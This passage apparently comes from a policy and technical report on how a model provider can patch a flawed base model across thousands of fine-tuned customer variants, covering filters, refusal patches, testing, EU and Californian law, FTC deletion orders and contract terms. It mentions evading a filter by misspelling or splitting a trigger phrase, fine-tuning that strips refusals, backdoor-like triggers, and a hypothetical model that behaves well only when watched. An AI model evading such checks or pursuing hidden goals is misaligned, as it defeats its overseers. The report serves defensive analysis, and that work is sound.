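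The provider's obvious first response to the odd phrase is a filter that blocks every request containing that exact phrase. Setting it up might take minutes, and it would protect all 2,000 hosted variants while engineers work on a patch. But people can misspell the phrase, translate it or split it across two messages, and some of those versions may still set off the flaw.

A classifier that recognizes looser versions of the phrase would also stop legitimate requests. Suppose the fleet receives ten million requests a day, and 100 of them contain some form of the phrase. If the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it will stop about 10,000 harmless requests a day to catch those 100. Some customers will also see more of these mistakes than others. An insurer's letters mention injuries, deaths and suicide far more often than a bakery's do, so a filter for violence or self-harm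 may work well for most customers and badly for the insurer. Microsoft advises customers to repeat their measurements after they add a filter.

Filters also miss harm that doesn't fit their categories. Instructions for breaking into a computer network, for example, may contain no violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm. Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, a training exercise, has students ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen and warns that the default filter may not block the reply. If the insurer's variant politely turns down a valid claim, a filter can't detect the harm from the letter unless it also has the policy and the facts of the case.

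A provider can't force a shared patch or filter on a variant that runs on somebody else's computer. Microsoft doesn't let customers download models that they fine-tune for its serverless service, so requests to those models have to pass through Microsoft's systems. Requests to a downloaded variant don't pass through the provider's systems. The customer could still use a hosted filter, since AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a way to check any text without calling a model on Bedrock. But the customer would have to set this up and could stop using it at any time. Similarly, the provider can publish a safety patch, but the customer would have to install it and could remove it later.

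### Wrong facts, bias and hidden goals

RESTA, SafetyLock, TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter all aim to restore refusals of harmful requests. A shared patch suits this repair unusually well because, unlike with other flaws, the right response to thousands of different requests is roughly the same.

Suppose the base model gives the deadline for customers to report a theft as 30 days, when the legal deadline is 60. Strengthening refusals won't correct the number. Knowledge editing could produce a weight change for this one fact, and the provider could add it to every variant. But the editing experiments described earlier and the results for refusal patches don't establish how well an edit would work on variants that already exist.

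Some filters check for wrong facts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises a feature called Automated Reasoning that identifies correct answers with up to 99% accuracy, but the figure comes from a sales page, and "up to" could include much lower accuracy. According to daily.dev, the feature doesn't work with the filters a company enforces across all its accounts, so it can't yet correct many variants at once.

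The evidence is better for bias. Arif and colleagues also trained their artificial tokens to reduce gender bias in Llama-2 and two versions of Vicuna. On 144 prompts about people's jobs, the patched models came close to models specially trained against bias. This shows that a very small addition can reduce bias in a particular model, but not that one addition works for many customers, whose own data may contain different biases.

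Han and Takahashi mention two methods for repairing hidden triggers, Mudjacking and Patcher, which aim to fix planted backdoors after a model is in use. These address a problem closer to the provider's than a general refusal patch does, because the odd phrase works like a backdoor even if nobody planted it. The provider could also adapt TRACE by adding dangerous requests that contain the phrase to both training steps. This seems promising because the provider knows which behavior to train against, but TRACE's published tests don't include a trigger.

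A hidden goal would be much harder to patch. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it seems likely that someone is checking, and otherwise works toward some aim of its own. Engineers need examples of the bad behavior to make a patch like RESTA's. To train one like TRACE's, they need to reproduce the problem and recognize when it has gone. They can't make either kind of patch for a goal that nobody has managed to bring out. Researchers could plant a known goal in a model and practice removing it, but success would be weak evidence that the same method would remove a goal that arose by accident. The experiments with these four patches measure answers to harmful requests, so even a 100% safety rate provides almost no evidence about hidden goals.

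### Testing after the patch

A shared patch can affect each variant differently, so the provider can't rely on a single test result. The three Llama models that got worse show that a patch can harm particular variants even when its average result is good. TRACE's results are more consistent, but they come from a small number of variants that the researchers trained themselves. If a provider has 2,000 customers, some will probably have changed their models in ways the simulation didn't cover.

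Han and Takahashi recommend testing each model with and without the patch before releasing it for any high-stakes use. They would accept an untested patch only for lower-stakes uses, or as a stopgap until the model can be tested. They also found that safety notes on model cards were a poor guide to which models a patch would help, so the provider can't use those notes to decide which variants to skip.

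A hosted service can realistically test every variant automatically. According to Microsoft documentation from March 2025, the company screens customers' training data for harmful content, then tests each fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. After a patch, the provider could repeat this kind of test and add harmless requests that look suspicious, since needless refusals were the most common side effect. The provider would still need the insurer's help to check whether the claims letters are as good as before.

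If the provider keeps the patch as a separate file for each variant, it can leave the patch off the variants that get worse and protect those with a filter instead. Adding the patch to the shared base is simpler and keeps every request as fast as before, but all 2,000 customers then get the patch at the same strength. To make an exception for the insurer, the provider would have to keep a second copy of the base running.

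## Who has to fix a variant under law and contract

Neither the provider nor the insurer has everything needed to repair the insurer's variant. The provider has the base weights and knows about the odd phrase, while the insurer has the claims letters and staff who can tell a good letter from a bad one. The insurer could retrain the variant, but has no reason to until it hears about the flaw. If the provider hosts the variant, it can patch it, but may not see the data that would show whether the patch had made the letters worse.

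The provider could tell its customers the phrase, but anyone who learns it can use it on unrepaired variants. If each of the 2,000 customers had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The provider might therefore repair the variants it hosts first and explain afterward. That order doesn't help customers who downloaded their variants, because they need the details to make the repair themselves.

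### When a customer becomes a provider in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and offers it in Europe under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version, so the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that July with its interpretation.

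A customer becomes the provider only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most capable models.) As a rough test, the Commission compares the amounts of computing used in training:

computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original model

A customer who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

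An ordinary LoRA run is nowhere near these thresholds. An Nvidia A100 chip can do at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, so the four-hour training run that Xu and colleagues reported uses no more than:

3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 14,400 seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

| What the insurer knows about its base | Threshold in operations | Four-hour runs needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
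| Training it took 10²⁴ operations | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 74,000 |
| Training figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 7,400 |
| Training figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 740,000 |

Retraining all 2,000 variants would use only about a quarter of the lowest threshold.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would apply sooner to customers who modify large models. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and expects more to do so later. But computing is a poor measure of lost safety, since Li and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to remove most of a Llama variant's refusals.

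A customer who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the customer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

A footnote in the guidelines may matter more to the insurer than the threshold. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, who counts as having modified it may depend on who controls the weights. On a hosted service, that is normally the provider. Elsewhere under the guidelines, any further development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Together, these passages suggest the insurer's hosted variant could legally be part of the provider's own model, though the Commission doesn't draw that conclusion and wants each case assessed individually.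 If the insurer instead downloads the base model and trains it privately, the insurer is clearly the one modifying it, but its training stays far below the threshold, so it doesn't become the provider.

These guidelines aren't binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The threshold isn't written into the Act, so the Act's 2026 amendments didn't change it.

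### Whether a recall of the base reaches its variants

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a base model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first discuss the problem with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

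Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. Full enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes further rules, in force since August 10, on how the Commission tests models and handles cases that may lead to a fine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended much of the AI Act in July, did not change Article 93. The power is new, and the AI Office may not have enough people to use it often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

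The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than engineers do. In the definitions reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page, withdrawal means stopping new supply, through measures to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available". Recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use of an AI system" that customers already have. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning products such as the insurer's letter-writing tool. Article 93 applies the same words to models but doesn't mention variants.

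A recall of the base would disable hosted variants if the provider had to take the base off its servers entirely, since W + BA can't run without W. If the provider only had to stop offering the base by itself, the variants could keep running, as they do for a year under Microsoft's retirement schedule. The Commission would therefore be wise to name the variants in its request.

The Commission could not stop a downloaded variant this way. Its request goes to the model's provider, which is not the insurer and can't disable the insurer's copy. An authority, usually a different one, would have to act against the insurer's tool instead. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems. If customers in ten countries had built tools on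 the flawed base, stopping everything could require the Commission to act on the model, the AI Office on the provider's own chatbot, and ten national authorities on the customers' tools.

### European duties to warn and repair

A provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build AI systems with it, and keep that documentation up to date. The Commission's FAQ lists the documentation's contents as the model's intended tasks, technical details, integration requirements and information about its training data. A flaw like the odd phrase isn't explicitly on the list, but there is a good argument for including it, because the documentation is supposed to help those companies understand the model's limitations. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A customer who downloaded an exempt model may have no right under these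 rules to be told about the flaw.

The duties are stronger for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Setting prices for life or health insurance is one of these uses, but drafting claims letters probably isn't. A company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose, becomes the system's provider in place of the original one. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider's duty to cooperate includes "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes" and giving them technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

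A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help it will give. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine. The rules apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

These start dates might discourage repairs for a while. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly (systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway). If replacing the base or retraining the adapter counted as a significant change, a customer would lose the exemption by repairing its variant. A narrow repair probably shouldn't count, but customers would benefit from a clear answer before they have to make one.

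Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must also allow the provider to "correct observed or reported misuse". The amending regulation makes what is reasonable depend partly on how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. This takes some account of the difficulty of correcting copies that other people control, but the regulation doesn't specify what the provider of a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 should do about them.

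### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the most expensive AI models that dealt directly with variants, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers would have had to write safety protocols that addressed harmful modifications of their models and gave the conditions for a "full shutdown". This meant stopping training as well as the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill's requirement to report safety incidents had the same limit, covering "the covered model or any covered model derivative controlled by the developer".

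The bill would have required our provider to be able to stop every variant it hosted, including those without the flaw, but not variants that had been downloaded. It did not specify how a developer should revert or repair variants.

According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill also kept the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. Above that amount, responsibility moved to the person who did the fine-tuning if the training also passed a computing threshold. A four-hour run on one rented chip costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the insurer's variant. The EU guidelines don't make the insurer the provider either, but they also don't clearly make the original provider responsible for a variant that the insurer trained on its own machines.

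Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Counting these operations prevents a developer from staying under the limit by splitting its training into stages. But the law doesn't require anyone to repair customers' variants, and it has no full-shutdown requirement. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

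SB 53 also covers only very serious harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists risks such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, or expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law might cover the flaw if the odd phrase made the base model give that kind of help, but it almost certainly would not cover a variant that wrongly turned down insurance claims.

### Orders to delete models

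The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete models because of the data used to build them. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had misled Facebook users about their data, to delete that data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from it, according to the order as quoted by Digiday.

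In 2021 the FTC used similar wording in a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo app. The company had to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users, as Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) report. It had 90 days to do so and had confirmed the deletion by January 2022, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Mintz counts three later settlements of this kind: with Kurbo and its owner, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data; with Edmodo; and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition.

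Suppose the FTC found that our provider had trained W partly on unlawfully obtained data and ordered deletion in the same words. A merged variant contains W, so the provider developed it "in part" with that data, and the wording would seem to cover every merged variant the provider held. A separate adapter is harder to classify. The insurer trained BA on its own lawful letters, but the training software calculated each adjustment by running those letters through W. Whether or not the order covered the adapter, deleting W would make it nearly useless. Soon after the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked how far the duty in that case extended to derived models.

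These orders are the closest American precedent for following a problem from one model into others, but their use here is limited in three ways. First, they responded to unlawful handling of data, and a base model can have a dangerous flaw even if its developer obtained all the data lawfully. Second, they came from settlements with particular companies, so they don't directly bind a customer who downloaded a variant, though an order could require the company to ask its customers to delete their copies. Third, deleting a variant also removes the insurer's training, and Everalbum didn't have to produce a repaired model that still did its old job.

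### Whether to regulate customers who fine-tune

Laws could put duties directly on customers who modify models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* and compare it with rules for drugs, aircraft, chemicals and food. They call people who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model "downstream developers" and those who made the original "upstream developers".

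The argument for regulating downstream developers directly is that they can increase a model's risks by making it more capable or weakening its safeguards, so rules that apply only to the upstream developer may achieve little. The customer also chooses the data and the use, and is usually the only one who can judge the results. If the insurer's variant learned from old letters to reject valid claims, it would be strange to expect the provider to find and fix the problem without seeing those letters.

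The argument against it is that there are many downstream developers, with different skills and purposes. A regulator would struggle to find them all, and a bakery that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' emails can't reasonably test whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. Broad rules could also deter useful work that adds little risk.

Aviation partly solves this by generally requiring approval for major changes to a certified aircraft. But this is easier with aircraft, which are expensive and have registered owners, unlike models on hubs. The weak lineage records on Hugging Face would also make it hard to work out whom to approve or warn.

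Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for downstream developers and regulation that makes upstream developers reduce the risks from later modification. They leave room for regulating downstream developers directly if those measures aren't enough. Relying mainly on upstream developers seems sensible for flaws like the odd phrase, which the provider can find once and correct in many hosted variants. It works less well for open-weight models, because the upstream developer loses control of them at release. In either case, the insurer should still check its own letters.

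### What the service terms settle

Most laws leave the details of repairs to the provider and its customers, so those details depend largely on their contract and the provider's published policies. Different terms matter for hosted and downloaded variants.

| Task | Hosted variant | Downloaded variant |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for harmful answers | The provider can do it automatically | The customer |
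| Testing the customer's own work | The customer | The customer |
| Warning about a flaw in the base | The provider | The provider, if it knows who has a copy |
| Stopping the variant | The provider or the customer | The customer |

Microsoft's pre-deployment safety test helps with refusals but isn't enough to certify the insurer's letters, so the insurer would be unwise to treat a pass as approval for its own use.

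OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement policies, including their emergency exceptions, are clearer about when a model will stop running than about what customers will be told about a flaw while it is still running. An insurer that receives only an end date can't tell whether to recheck the letters its variant has already sent, or whether its merged copy on another server has the same flaw.

The insurer could ask for terms that fill these gaps. The EU's list of duties for high-risk systems is a useful model even where the law doesn't require it. For a flaw in the base, the contract might require the provider to:

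1. Identify the affected base versions and tell the insurer within a fixed number of days, under a promise of secrecy if the details are dangerous.
2. Give the insurer access to the repaired base, so that it can test its adapter before the switch.
3. Keep the old base and adapter until the insurer accepts the new combination, unless the flaw is too dangerous to leave running.
4. Pay for retraining if the old adapter doesn't work on the repaired base.

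In return, the insurer would promise to keep its training data, name a person who can receive warnings, and test the repaired variant promptly. The provider would also want the right to stop the variant if the insurer didn't respond. Payment would probably be the hardest term to agree on. Four chip-hours cost very little, but the insurer's staff might need several days to check the new letters. Up to 2,000 customers would bill the provider for the same work at once.
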